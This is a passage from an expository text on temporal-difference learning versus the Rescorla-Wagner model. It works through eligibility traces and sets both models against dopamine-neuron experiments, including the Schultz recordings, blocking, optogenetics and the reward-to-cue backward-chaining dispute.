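Now consider n tosses of a biased coin that lands heads with probability α. There are two ways to have at least k heads after n tosses. Either there were already k after n − 1 tosses and the last one was a tail, or there were at least k − 1 and the last one was a head. (If there were already k, a final head does no harm, and the second case includes it.) The probability of at least k heads therefore follows the same equation as V_n(k). It also has the same starting values, since zero tosses can't produce any heads and the probability of at least zero heads is always 1. So

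V_n(k) = P(Binomial(n, α) ≥ k)

The coin is only a way to calculate the sum, and nothing in the learning is random. The formula applies only if the learner visits distinct states in the same order on every trial. If γ is below 1, the same probability is multiplied by γ^(k−1), so with γ = 0.95 the tone's value in the example would level off at 0.95³, or about 0.86.

The error that occurs j steps before the juice is the difference between two neighbouring values. On trial n + 1, for any step after the tone, it is

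P(Binomial(n, α) = j) = C(n, j) α^j (1 − α)^(n−j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j tosses out of n. This is a bump centred nα steps before the juice, so it travels back α steps per trial. It also spreads out, with a standard deviation of √(nα(1 − α)). At a learning rate of 0.1, after 50 trials the bump is centred five steps before the juice, with a standard deviation of about two steps and a peak of only 0.18. The error that started at the juice with a size of 1 becomes low and broad on the way, and when it reaches the tone it piles up there into a single large error. Whether dopamine neurons show such a bump is a matter for experiment.

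The bump takes about k/α trials to reach a cue k steps before the juice, where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1 and a cue ten steps before the juice, that is about 100 trials. The exact formula puts the cue's prediction at 0.51 of its final value after 97 trials and 0.55 after 100. If the cue were associated with the juice directly, at the same learning rate, its prediction would pass half its final value on the seventh trial.

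The predicted speed of learning therefore depends heavily on the length of a time step. If the tone comes two seconds before the juice and a step lasts half a second, the tone is four steps early and reaches half its final value after about 40 trials at α = 0.1. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, the tone is 20 steps early and needs about 200 trials. The theory doesn't specify the length of a step, so a modeller can match many different learning speeds by changing the step length or the learning rate.

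### Second-order conditioning and cues in series

In a simple example of second-order conditioning, the light and then the trained tone each last one step. The light starts with a value of 0 and the tone with a value of 1, and the learning rate is 0.2. On the first trial, the tone causes an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, which raises the light's value to 0.2. The missing juice then causes an error of −1, which lowers the tone's value to 0.8. Over the next three trials the light's value rises to 0.32, 0.38 and 0.41, while the tone's keeps falling. After the fifth trial the light's value is higher than the tone's and starts to decline, and it is below 0.06 after 20 trials.

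Mondragón and colleagues suggest that the Rescorla-Wagner model could handle this case if one assumes that a trained cue acts as an ordinary reward. That would work, but the model would need this as an extra assumption, whereas in temporal-difference learning it follows from the definition of value.

The light can also become inhibitory if it stays on during the tone. The negative errors that weaken the tone then also reduce the light's later component below zero, as in the Rescorla-Wagner calculation, while the light's first component rises and falls as before. This roughly matches the shift from excitation to inhibition that Muñiz-Diez, Muñiz-Moreno and Loy describe, although the fit would depend on when and how the experimenter tests the light.

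The two models also make different predictions about blocking when cues come in series. Both predict blocking in Kamin's experiment, where the light and noise began together. If a light instead begins before a trained tone and juice still follows, the Rescorla-Wagner model again predicts blocking because it ignores order within the trial. In temporal-difference learning, the tone causes an error of 1 on the first trial because nothing predicted it. Over repeated trials, the light gains value from this error until it fully predicts the tone. Sutton and Barto report that James Kehoe, Bernard Schreurs and Peter Graham tested and confirmed a new prediction of the 1981 model about blocking with cues in series. This result is better evidence for the approach than the effects that the model was designed to reproduce.

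### Why learn from a guess?

Temporal-difference learning corrects one estimate with a later one, which may also be wrong, even when the real outcome will soon be available. Sutton used a board game to show why this can work better than waiting for the outcome. Suppose a player knows from long experience that a certain position leads to a loss 90 percent of the time. The player then reaches an unfamiliar position, which leads to the bad one, but wins anyway. A learner that waits for the outcome would conclude that the new position is good. A temporal-difference learner would conclude that it is bad, which is probably right, since the win was mostly luck. The value of the bad position is based on many earlier games, so it is a less noisy guide than the result of one.

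Sutton also proved that the average predictions of the simplest version of the method converge on the correct values if the learning rate is small enough and three conditions hold. The chance of each next state must depend only on the current state, every sequence must eventually end, and the inputs for different states must be linearly independent, meaning that no state's input is a weighted sum of the others'. The complete serial compound always meets the last condition. No one had proved convergence for any temporal-difference method before, although people had been using such methods since Samuel.

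The first condition matters most, and Sutton gave an example of what happens without it. Suppose the bad position usually leads to a loss, but always leads to a win when reached from the unfamiliar position. The temporal-difference learner still gives the unfamiliar position too low a value, because its value for the bad position is an average over all the ways of reaching it. A learner that waits for the outcome values the unfamiliar position correctly. The temporal-difference learner could avoid the mistake only if its representation of the bad position included how the game got there.

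Temporal-difference learning also gives credit purely by order in time, so the immediately preceding state gets credit whether or not it had anything to do with the reward. Sutton contrasts this with John Holland's "bucket brigade" of 1986, in which the rules of a computer program pass strength back along a chain, and each rule receives credit only from later rules that it helped to activate.

### Eligibility traces and TD(λ)

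Learning in the worked chain is slow because each error corrects only one state, but the theory has never required this. The 1981 model already had a trace of recent cues, and in 1988 Sutton generalized the idea into a family of methods called TD(λ), where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far back each error's corrections extend.

Every input has an eligibility trace e_i, which grows when the input is active and fades afterwards. At each step the learner computes

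e_i(t) = γλe_i(t−1) + x_i(t)

Δw_i = αδ(t)e_i(t)

With λ = 0, the trace covers only the current state, and the method, called TD(0), produces the chain described above. With λ = 0.9 and γ = 1, the state one step back receives 90 percent of the current state's correction, the state two steps back receives 81 percent, and so on.

Sutton's original equation was for a single final outcome, with P_t as the prediction at time t:

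Δw_t = α(P_{t+1} − P_t) Σ_{k=1}^{t} λ^(t−k) ∇_w P_k

The gradient ∇_w P_k shows how much each weight affects the prediction at time k. When the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, the gradient is the input at time k, so the λ-weighted sum of gradients is the eligibility trace. The 1988 trace decays by λ alone, while in the version Mondragón and colleagues use, its decay also depends on γ. They also cap the trace at 1 so that it can't keep growing while an input stays active.

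With λ = 1, the learner makes the same total correction on each sequence as one that waits for the outcome, because the final error is the sum of the changes between successive predictions. If the forecast chance of rain goes from 50 percent to 75, then to 60, and then it rains, the changes are +25, −15 and +40. They add up to 50, the difference between the first forecast and the outcome. The temporal-difference learner can make each part of the correction as it goes, without storing the earlier predictions.

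In the tone-and-juice example, the first drop of juice now affects all four states at once. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.9, step 4 rises to 0.2, step 3 to 0.18, step 2 to 0.162 and the tone to 0.146. The value of the tone over the first five trials is then:

| After trial | λ = 0 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.146 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.272 | 0.360 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.381 | 0.488 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.475 | 0.590 |
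| 5 | 0.007 | 0.556 | 0.672 |

The tone passes one half on the fifth trial with λ = 0.9, compared with the nineteenth with λ = 0. The travelling bump almost disappears as well. On the second trial with λ = 0.9, the error is 0.8 at the juice and 0.146 at the tone, but no more than 0.02 at any step in between. A recording with no bump would therefore count against TD(0), but not against a learner with long traces. (How far such traces can make up for a chain with missing or variable links is a separate question.)

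Long traces bring back the noise that learning from the next prediction avoids. Sutton measured this with a random walk along a row of seven positions. Each walk began in the middle and moved left or right with equal probability until it reached an end. The learner had to estimate the chance of finishing on the right from each of the five inner positions. Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and compared seven settings of λ.

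When the learners trained repeatedly on each set of walks until their weights settled, λ = 0 gave the smallest average error and λ = 1 by far the largest. This was surprising because a learner with λ = 1 fits the outcomes in the training set as closely as possible, though a close fit to ten walks doesn't guarantee a good prediction of the next one. Sutton proved that TD(0) instead converges on the values that would be correct if the observed frequencies of moves from each position were the true probabilities.

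When the learners went through each set only once, the best λ was about 0.3, and λ = 1 was again the worst. TD(0) was no longer the best because it passes information back slowly. If a walk goes from the middle through the next two positions and off the right-hand end, only the value of the last position before the end changes. Each repetition of the walk would move the change back one more position, but these learners went through each walk only once.

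Sutton noted that the learner could also avoid this delay by working through the sequence in reverse. It would first update the last position from the outcome, then the one before it from that new value, and so on, so that a single walk would change every position. But the learner would have to remember the whole sequence and wait for it to end, and Sutton recommended this method only for learning offline from stored data.

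## Dopamine recordings set against the two models, from 1993

Schultz, Apicella and Ljungberg (1993), in *Responses of Monkey Dopamine Neurons to Reward and Conditioned Stimuli*, examined how dopamine neurons behave while a monkey learns a task in stages, and whether they stay active while the monkey keeps an instruction in mind. The researchers did not set out to test either model. They recorded from 239 neurons in two macaques. Each monkey rested a hand on a key and watched for two lights. An instruction light showed which of two levers to touch, and a go light signalled the monkey to reach for it. Juice came half a second after the monkey touched the correct lever.

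The tasks differed in the gap between the lights. After training, the neurons responded as follows:

| Gap between the lights | Neurons that fired to the instruction light | Neurons that fired to the go light |
|---|---|---|
| None (both came on together) | 26 of 55 (47%) | the same event |
| Always 1 second | 17 of 35 (49%) | 3 of 35 (9%) |
| Random, 2.5 to 3.5 seconds | 28 of 73 (38%) | 36 of 73 (49%) |

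The go light predicted juice in all three tasks, but few neurons responded to it when it followed the instruction light after a fixed gap, which made its timing predictable. With the fixed gap, the monkeys also looked toward the instruction light but not the go light, and some of their reaches began too early to be reactions to the go light.

Juice excited 19 of 76 neurons (25 percent) while the monkeys were learning, and 14 of 163 (9 percent) afterwards. Nine of the neurons that fired in response to juice were also recorded in trials when the monkey chose the wrong lever and got none. Their firing fell by an average of 59 percent at the moment the juice would have come. Nothing visible or audible happened then, so the timing must have come from inside the animal.

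No dopamine neuron stayed active through the gap between the lights. Schultz and colleagues concluded from this that dopamine neurons do not encode the expectation of reward, and described the bursts as part of attention and motivation. But a neuron that signals changes in expectation would also be silent while the expectation stays constant.

### The temporal-difference reading

Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996), in *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning*, proposed that dopamine neurons signal a temporal-difference error. In their model, each neuron adds an input for the reward to an input for the change in predicted reward from one moment to the next, and the sum moves its firing above or below the resting rate. That sum is the temporal-difference error with a discount factor of 1. Because many inputs converge on few neurons, the output can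 only be a single number, which the neurons' branching axons deliver widely.

The simulated learner used the complete serial compound, which gives each moment after a cue its own label. A light came on at step 41 and juice arrived at step 54. With a learning rate of 0.3, the main error moved from the juice to the light over about 60 trials. On occasional trials without juice, the output dropped below its resting level at step 54.

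Montague and colleagues also simulated the two-light tasks. When the go light always came 10 steps after the instruction light, the learner stopped producing an error at the go light. When the gap varied between 9 and 11 steps, errors remained after 500 trials. This matches the table, but only loosely. One drop of juice is still to come both just before and just after the go light, so without discounting, a learner with correct values would produce no error there. The simulated errors arose because the time labels of the two lights lined up differently from trial to trial, and they were negative as well as positive. Montague and colleagues suggested that the positive errors would add spikes, while the negative ones would be hard to see in a neuron that already fires slowly. In the monkeys, firing rose by an average of 106 percent at the go light and 77 percent at the instruction light. It's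 hard to see why leftover errors would make the response to the go light the larger one.

In a 1997 paper, Schultz and colleagues brought the recordings and the theory together. To use a prediction-error signal, they wrote, a brain would need a measure of reward, a measure of how the prediction is changing, a place to add the two, and a way of sending the result to wherever predictions are stored. They argued that dopamine neurons meet the first three conditions. They also made a prediction that nobody had tested. After a monkey learns that one light leads to a second light and then to juice, omitting the second light should make the neurons pause their firing when that light was due, even though no juice was due at that moment.

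The paper's figure of 55 to 80 percent of neurons applies to each response separately, so fewer may have shown the whole pattern. The share also depended on the task, and in the 1993 experiment it was 25 percent. Those monkeys had already mastered a simpler task for the same juice, so the juice was probably never a complete surprise. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (Schultz, 2013), a review, gave 75 to 80 percent for unpredicted rewards and 60 to 75 percent for cues. Even on these figures, at least a fifth of the neurons don't fit the pattern.

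### The two models side by side

The table assumes one unit of juice, a fully trained animal (except in the first row) and no discounting. The Rescorla-Wagner column uses the original model, which treats a trial as a single event.

| Event | Rescorla-Wagner | Temporal-difference learning | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredicted juice | Error of 1, burst | Error of 1, burst | Burst |
| Trained cue | Error of 0, no response | Error of 1, burst | Burst |
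| Predicted juice | Error of 0, no response | Error of 0, no response | Little or no response |
| Omitted juice | Error of −1, pause at no particular time | Error of −1 when the juice was due, pause | Pause when the juice was due |
| Juice half a second late | Error of 0, no response | Error of −1 at the usual time, then 1 at the juice | Pause, then burst |
| Earlier cue added before the first | Error of 0 at both cues | Error of 1 at the new cue, 0 at the old one | With a fixed gap, 49% of neurons fired to the new cue and 9% to the old one |

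The Rescorla-Wagner model gives no burst at the cue because no juice arrives then and the animal expects none at that moment. More training doesn't change this, because it only makes the animal more certain that juice comes later. Entering the cue's full strength into the equation at that moment gives an error of 0 − 1 = −1, which would produce a pause instead of a burst.

In temporal-difference learning, the cue raises the value from 0 to 1, producing an error of 1. This error remains however long training lasts, as long as nothing predicts the cue. Once an earlier cue predicts it, the value is already 1 when the original cue appears, so the error there is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0.

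The response to late juice is weaker evidence against the Rescorla-Wagner model than the table suggests. A version of that model applied to each labelled moment of the trial would also predict a pause at the usual time and firing at the late juice. It would still predict no burst at the cue, so only the two cue rows distinguish the models.

The temporal-difference model of 1996 predicted that early juice would cause a burst, followed by a pause at the usual time, because the light's later labels would still predict juice. Schultz and colleagues reported that neurons fired when juice came half a second early but did not pause afterwards. The samples were small. Six of the eight neurons tested with early juice showed this pattern. Of the 14 tested with late juice, nine paused at the usual time and eight fired at the juice. The most likely explanation is that the monkeys treated the juice as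 the end of the trial and stopped expecting more. A modeller can add this by letting the juice switch off the remaining labels, which changes the representation of time but not the error rule.

The size of the cue response also helps compare the two models, because only temporal-difference learning discounts delayed rewards. Schultz describes monkeys whose dopamine neurons responded less to cues as the delay to the same amount of juice grew from 2 to 16 seconds. Temporal-difference learning predicts this decline, but a constant discount factor gives the wrong curve. The monkeys' choices implied that juice after 4, 8 and 16 seconds was worth 75, 50 and 25 percent as much as juice after 2 seconds. A constant discount factor that matches the value at 4 seconds multiplies the value by 0.75 for every 2 seconds of added delay, which leaves 0.75³, or 42 percent, at 8 seconds and 0.75⁷, or 13 percent,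 at 16 seconds. A hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, fits better. The neurons also fired more to the juice after longer delays, perhaps because the monkeys were less sure when it would come.

### Could the burst be the cue's associative strength?

A defender of the Rescorla-Wagner model could reply that the cue's associative strength grows during training. Dopamine neurons might signal that strength when the cue appears and the prediction error when juice arrives. This would account for every row of the table except the last, if the errors also had the right timing.

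The short duration of the response counts against this idea. A trained tone predicts juice until the juice comes, so a neuron that signalled the tone's strength should fire throughout the delay. The recorded bursts lasted a fraction of a second, and no neuron in the two-light tasks fired throughout the gap. The go light also gained strength in the first task, and the Rescorla-Wagner equation predicts that it should have kept that strength, since juice still followed and the error was zero. Yet with the fixed gap, only 3 of 35 neurons responded to the go light.

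A defender of the Rescorla-Wagner model could instead propose that the neurons signal changes in total associative strength. They would then respond briefly to the tone and not respond to a cue that an earlier cue had fully predicted. But adding the reward to the change in prediction gives r(t) + V(t+1) − V(t), which is the temporal-difference error without discounting.

The two models still differ on what the burst at the cue does. In temporal-difference learning, it trains whatever came before the cue. In a Rescorla-Wagner learner with this extra signal, it would be a by-product that trains nothing. Settling this takes an experiment that removes the burst, because recordings alone can't show its effect on learning. Recordings from trained animals also don't show how the cue acquired its value. Whether the burst moves gradually from juice to cue during training is a separate dispute.

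### Blocking in dopamine neurons

If dopamine neurons signal the errors that drive learning, Kamin's blocking procedure should affect their responses as well as the animal's behavior. Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001), in *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, tested this in monkeys, using pictures on a screen and juice that came 1.5 seconds later regardless of what the monkey did.

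| Stage | Blocking pictures | Control pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, then juice | B, no juice |
| 2 | A and X together, then juice | B and Y together, then juice |
| 3 | X alone | Y alone |

X and Y came with juice equally often, but A already predicted the juice that followed X. The error in the second stage therefore started near 1 − 1 = 0 for X and 1 − 0 = 1 for Y.

| Measure | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
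| Median time spent licking in the 2 seconds after the picture | 0 ms | 323 ms |
| Neurons that fired to the picture (of 85) | 16 | 55 |
| Neurons that paused when no juice followed (of 85) | 1 | 30 |
| Neurons that fired to the juice early in stage 2 (of 38) | 9 | 19 |

The monkeys looked at all four pictures, so they had not missed X. As a test, the researchers gave juice after X while recording from three more neurons, and all three fired, as they should if X did not predict juice.

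All 16 neurons that fired to X also fired to Y, and ten of them responded about equally to both, which seems to conflict with a theory in which X has no value. But 13 of the 16 had also fired to B before B had ever come with juice, and a surprise drop of juice after B still excited them. Waelti and colleagues suggested that the neurons reacted to X and B because they resembled the pictures that did predict juice.

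According to Schultz, the dopamine response to a cue has two parts. The first begins within 100 milliseconds and is the same whatever the cue predicts, and the second reflects the cue's value. In one experiment, lowering the overall chance of reward from 75 to 25 percent cut the share of neurons that fired to unrewarded cues from 63 percent to 1 percent. The first part therefore seems to occur before information identifying the cue reaches the neuron. In the blocking experiment, half of the 16 neurons fired briefly to X, the blocked cue, and then paused. Measuring the two parts together will make dopamine responses look less selective than they are.

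The blocking experiment rules out the idea that a cue comes to excite dopamine neurons just by being paired with juice. Temporal-difference learning and the Rescorla-Wagner model both predict blocking, so the result for X doesn't favour one over the other. Only temporal-difference learning explains why a neuron fires at Y at all.

### Several rewards in a row

When the only reward is a single drop of juice, a prediction of the next reward is hard to distinguish from a prediction of all future rewards. Schultz describes a task in which monkeys went through a sequence of steps, each with its own chance of reward, which rose toward the end. The numbers below are invented to show why this task helps distinguish the two predictions. Values use a discount factor of 0.5.

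| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected juice at this step | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Discounted sum of this and all later juice | 0.84 | 1.29 | 1.58 | 1.35 | 0.90 |

The expected juice rises and then levels off. The discounted sum peaks in the middle, where the chance of juice is already high and several more chances remain. The temporal-difference error at each step is this sum minus what the monkey already predicted from earlier cues. The dopamine responses closely followed the calculated errors, and Schultz called this the most complete match with the temporal-difference model up to that time. A model that predicts only the current step's juice gives no reason to expect a smaller response at the end of the sequence than in the middle.

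Other results in the same review show that neither model is enough in its simple form. After a run of trials without reward, both models lower their prediction, so the next reward should cause a larger error. But in one task, where the chance of reward rose with each unrewarded trial, the dopamine response to reward got smaller as the run got longer, so the prediction behind it must have reflected the rising chance of reward. A temporal-difference learner could do the same if its state included the number of trials since the last reward. Its error rule would not change, but much of the explanation would then depend on how the animal represents its situation.

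### Causal tests

A neuron can carry an error signal that the brain does not use, but there was already some evidence that dopamine affects learning. Schultz and colleagues noted that rats press a bar to stimulate these pathways electrically, often choosing this over food, and that drugs that block dopamine receptors slow learning. Neither method can add or remove a single burst of firing, but optogenetics can. It makes chosen neurons sensitive to light, so that light from an optical fibre can switch them on or off for as little as a fraction of a second.

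In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used this technique on rats in the blocking procedure, activating dopamine neurons as the fully predicted reward arrived. The rats then learned about the added cue, which blocking would normally prevent. In terms of the models, the natural error was 1 − 1 = 0 and the light supplied a positive error. In a second experiment, on extinction, activating the neurons when the missing reward was due helped keep the rats responding to the cue. These effects outlasted the stimulation. Dudhabhate and Costa cite experiments in which briefly silencing dopamine neurons had the effect of a negative error.

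The result shows that a burst at the time of reward can cause learning, but the Rescorla-Wagner model predicts that just as well. A simpler interpretation is that the rats find the stimulation rewarding. It would then amount to a larger reward and undo blocking, as Kamin's stronger shock did.

To separate the models, an experimenter has to interfere with the burst at the cue. This is what Maes, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function as temporal difference prediction errors*, did. They suppressed dopamine activity at the start of a trained cue in two procedures for which the competing ideas make opposite predictions:

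| Procedure | If the burst is the cue's prediction of reward | If the burst is a prediction error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Without the burst, nothing predicts the reward, so the rats learn about the added cue | The stored prediction survives, so blocking continues | Blocking continued |
| Second-order conditioning | The rats may or may not learn, depending on what else is assumed | Without the burst, the trained cue can't train the new one, so learning fails | Learning failed |

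The blocking result is direct evidence against the idea that dopamine signals associative strength. If the burst carried the trained cue's prediction, removing the burst would have left the reward unpredicted, and the rats would have learned about the added cue from the resulting error. In the second-order experiment, the rats needed the burst at a cue to learn about the preceding cue, which shows that the burst is not just a by-product.

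One ambiguity remains, since silencing the neurons too strongly could create a negative error instead of just removing a positive one. In either case, the error signal at the trained cue would explain why learning about the new cue failed. Starkweather and Uchida, in *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors*, likewise interpret the optogenetic studies as evidence that dopamine bursts function as temporal-difference errors.

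Several of the same researchers doubted that the error was one of predicting value. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, objected that earlier studies had rarely stimulated dopamine neurons under conditions in which a natural error would occur. In three experiments, they activated the neurons while rats learned that one event followed another, with and without reward. If a burst adds value to whatever came before it, the earlier cues should have become valuable in themselves, but they did not. The rats instead learned which event followed which. These results suggest that a burst at a cue does drive learning, as temporal-difference learning requires, but that the rats learn more from it than a single number for future reward.

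### Errors about neutral cues

Both models predict that dopamine should not respond when two neutral sounds are played one after the other without food, because all rewards and values are zero and so every error is zero. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, tested this in rats with a fluorescent sensor that measures dopamine release. The rats heard sound A followed by B, and sound C followed by D.

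Dopamine rose at all four sounds at first, possibly because they were new, as novelty often excites dopamine neurons. The responses faded with repetition, but those to B and D, which another sound predicted, faded faster and further than those to A and C. The difference appeared in 14 rats, both in the nucleus accumbens and in part of the upper striatum. When the researchers later paired B with food, dopamine release in the accumbens showed the usual pattern, growing at the cue and shrinking at the food. The odd responses therefore came from a region where dopamine otherwise behaves as temporal-difference learning predicts.

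Two follow-up experiments tested whether prediction was really responsible:

- In five rats, the researchers reversed the order after three ordinary trials, so that B came before A and D before C. The responses to B and D returned at once, although these sounds were no newer than before. The responses to A and C began to shrink.
- In six other rats, they kept the order but swapped the second sounds, so that D followed A and B followed C. A sound still followed each first sound, but it was the wrong one. Dopamine release after the swapped sounds increased.

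The order reversal is more convincing than the swap. The response to the swap developed slowly, and the researchers measured it one to three seconds after the sound began, well after an ordinary burst ends. They suggested that the rats needed time to recognize the wrong sound. This is plausible, but it is an after-the-fact explanation, and each rat had only three swapped trials.

A defender of the value account could say that new sounds have some value of their own because they might turn out to matter. Costa and colleagues reply that the responses to A and C should then have grown with training, as the response to a food cue does, but they declined. This reply is effective against the claim that the sounds were like a reward, but less so against the claim that they had a novelty value that wore off. Such a value alone, however, would not explain why reversing the order brought back the responses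 to B and D.

In a later test, after B had been paired with food, normal rats went to the food port more during A than during C, evidently because they had learned that A leads to B. But their dopamine release was about the same for A and C, whereas an earlier study of dopamine neurons' firing had found a larger response to A. If the prediction error reflected inferred value, release should also have been greater for A. The researchers think that dopamine release may not follow firing exactly.

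These results contradict the claim that dopamine signals only errors about reward, but not the idea that an error can occur at a cue. They extend that idea to cues that have never led to reward. Researchers who reject the temporal-difference interpretation altogether rely on other experiments, in which animals may link a reward to earlier cues after receiving it.

### Bursts and behaviour

Experimenters can't observe a rat's predictions, so they usually infer them from behaviour such as licking. Temporal-difference learning doesn't specify what produces this behaviour. Researchers commonly assume that the behaviour follows the animal's current estimate of value. Under that assumption, a burst of dopamine can change behaviour only by first changing what the animal has learned.

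Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, challenge this assumption. Using computational models and data analysis, they found evidence that dopamine also affects responding directly. In their proposed model, the same prediction error updates the value of the cue for later trials and makes the animal respond more on the present one.

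This complicates the use of licking to measure value. If a cue evokes an unusually large burst on one trial and the animal licks more, the animal may have learned that the cue is worth more, or the burst may just have invigorated it. The same problem affects any optogenetic experiment that measures responding while the light is on. An effect that outlasts the stimulation, as in the blocking experiment of 2013, is better evidence of learning, since the direct effect of a burst should be gone by then.

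## Whether the dopamine burst moves back from reward to cue, from 2005

Recordings in the 1990s mostly compared dopamine neurons before and after training, so they showed that the burst ends up at the cue but not how it gets there. In the simplest temporal-difference model, TD(0), the prediction error moves back from the reward to the cue as a low bump. With long eligibility traces, the error shrinks at the reward and grows at the cue without appearing in between.

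The table shows how much of the error on a trial occurs at the cue, at the juice and at the steps between them in each of the two versions. The cue comes ten steps before one unit of juice, the learning rate is 0.1, and there is no discounting.

| During trial | TD(0): cue | TD(0): steps between | TD(0): juice | λ = 1: cue | λ = 1: steps between | λ = 1: juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.48 |
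| 51 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 101 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

In TD(0), the response to the juice has nearly vanished before the response to the cue begins, and for dozens of trials almost all of the error occurs during the delay between cue and juice, when nothing happens. With λ = 1, the two responses overlap. An experimenter can therefore look for activity during the delay and check which response changes first.

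### Overlapping bursts in rats

In 2005, Pan, Schmidt, Wickens and Hyland recorded single dopamine neurons in awake rats during conditioning. After the neurons began firing to the cue, they also kept firing to the predicted reward, at least early in training. No burst moved through the interval between cue and reward. Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024), in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*, single out this experiment because most published studies had not shown the neurons' responses during learning.

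Pan and colleagues could reproduce the overlap only with long-lasting eligibility traces and a low learning rate. The long traces remove the bump, and the low learning rate keeps both responses visible for long enough to record them. With λ = 1, the response to the reward halves in about seven trials at a learning rate of 0.1 and in 69 trials at 0.01.

The missing bump therefore counts against TD(0) but not against temporal-difference learning in general, which allows any value of λ. Because the general theory is compatible with both a bump and no bump, it is hard to refute by looking for one.

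A real bump would also be easy to miss because it is low and broad. Animals learn at different speeds, so on any given trial the bump would be at a different point between cue and reward in each animal, and averaging across animals would flatten it further.

### A ramp in the average

In 2003, Christopher Fiorillo, Philippe Tobler and Wolfram Schultz published an experiment that became the subject of a dispute about backward chaining. They showed macaques five pictures, each followed by juice with a different probability (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1). Each picture stayed on for two seconds. Dopamine neurons fired more to pictures with a higher probability of juice, as temporal-difference learning predicts. But firing averaged over trials also climbed steadily during the two seconds before the juice was due. The climb was steepest when the probability was 0.5, so the researchers proposed that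 it signals uncertainty about the reward.

The rise in firing before the juice was a problem for temporal-difference learning. If the rise is reliable, the picture predicts it, so a learner should come to expect it until no error remains. The average response at the time of the juice should also have been zero, with positive errors on rewarded trials balancing negative ones on unrewarded trials, but it stayed positive over months of training.

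In *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005) argued that both effects come from averaging. Because dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, their rate can rise much further than it can fall. In Fiorillo's data, positive prediction errors raised firing by about 270 percent, while negative ones lowered it by about 55 percent. Errors that cancel out in the learner's calculation therefore don't cancel out in an average of spikes.

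Suppose the juice comes with probability p, and the monkey has learned to predict p. The error is 1 − p on rewarded trials and −p on unrewarded ones. If negative errors appear in the firing at a fraction d of their true size, the average response when the juice is due is

p(1 − p) − d(1 − p)p = (1 − d)p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) is the variance of the reward and is largest at even odds. The average firing therefore increases with uncertainty even though the neurons signal only prediction errors.

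The ramp follows from the same reasoning if errors travel back step by step. The table traces the outcome of one trial at even odds, with a learning rate of 0.2 and d = 1/6, the value Niv and colleagues used in their simulations.

| Where the error appears | If the trial had juice | If it had none | True average | Average in the firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the juice, on the same trial | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.21 |
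| One step earlier, on the next trial | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Two steps earlier, on the trial after that | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.01 |

Errors left over from older trials add to these numbers without changing the direction of the slope. Each trial contains small positive and negative errors moving back toward the picture, and the smooth ramp appears only when trials are averaged.

The two explanations differ over trace conditioning, in which a gap separates the picture from the juice. The monkey has to judge when the juice is due, so it is at least as uncertain as it is without the gap, and a signal of uncertainty should be at least as large. In experiments by Genela Morris and colleagues, the ramp became small or disappeared, while the average response at the time of the juice remained. Niv and colleagues could explain this if monkeys learn more slowly across a gap. Slower learning would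 shrink the travelling errors, and so the ramp, but the learning rate does not appear in the formula for the response at the juice. However, they proposed this explanation after the data were available, and the lower learning rate is an assumption.

Niv and colleagues proposed a more direct test, averaging over many neurons recorded together on one trial instead of over many trials. A signal of uncertainty should still produce a smooth ramp, while travelling errors should produce irregular rises and dips that depend on the outcomes of the last few trials. Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz rejected the averaging explanation in a reply the same year.

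Niv and colleagues called the ramp the best evidence then available for how the burst moves to the cue. This claim is hard to reconcile with Pan's conclusion about rats. With very long traces, juice on one trial raises the predictions at every step by about the same amount, so the next trial has almost no errors during the delay and the average across trials has no ramp. An intermediate λ might produce a little of both patterns, but a large ramp and a complete absence of travelling errors would need different explanations.

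### Which response changes first in mice

Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, followed the two responses in mice over three weeks. An odour lasted one second, and water arrived a second after it ended. The researchers used optical fibres to measure light from a protein that glows when dopamine axons are active.

In ten untrained mice, the axons in the lower striatum responded strongly to the water on the first day but not to the odour. The response to the water shrank over the first seven days. A reliable response to the odour was still absent on the seventh day and appeared only after two weeks. Unannounced water produced the same response throughout, so a fading sensor can't explain the decline.

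Pan's rats had both responses at once, whereas these mice went through a period with little of either. TD(0) predicts such a period (see trial 51 in the first table). But it also predicts that the error is moving back through the delay during this period, and a decline in the response to water followed much later by a rise in the response to the odour doesn't establish that. Two separate processes, one that suppresses the response to expected water and a slower one that builds the response to the odour, would produce the same order.

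Menegas and colleagues also trained nine mice on a new odour every day for a week before measuring how they learned another. The changes came in the same order, but now within a single session. The axons' response to the water had fallen by trials six to ten, but in the first 15 trials they did not respond differently to the rewarded odour and an unrewarded one. The mice licked more after the rewarded odour within ten trials, before the axons' responses to the two odours differed.

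The mice may have learned what the odour meant before their dopamine neurons responded to it, but backward chaining could also explain the result. In a chain, value rises first in the moments just before the water. The researchers counted licks over the whole two seconds from the odour to the water, so licking early in training could reflect predictions that had not yet reached the odour.

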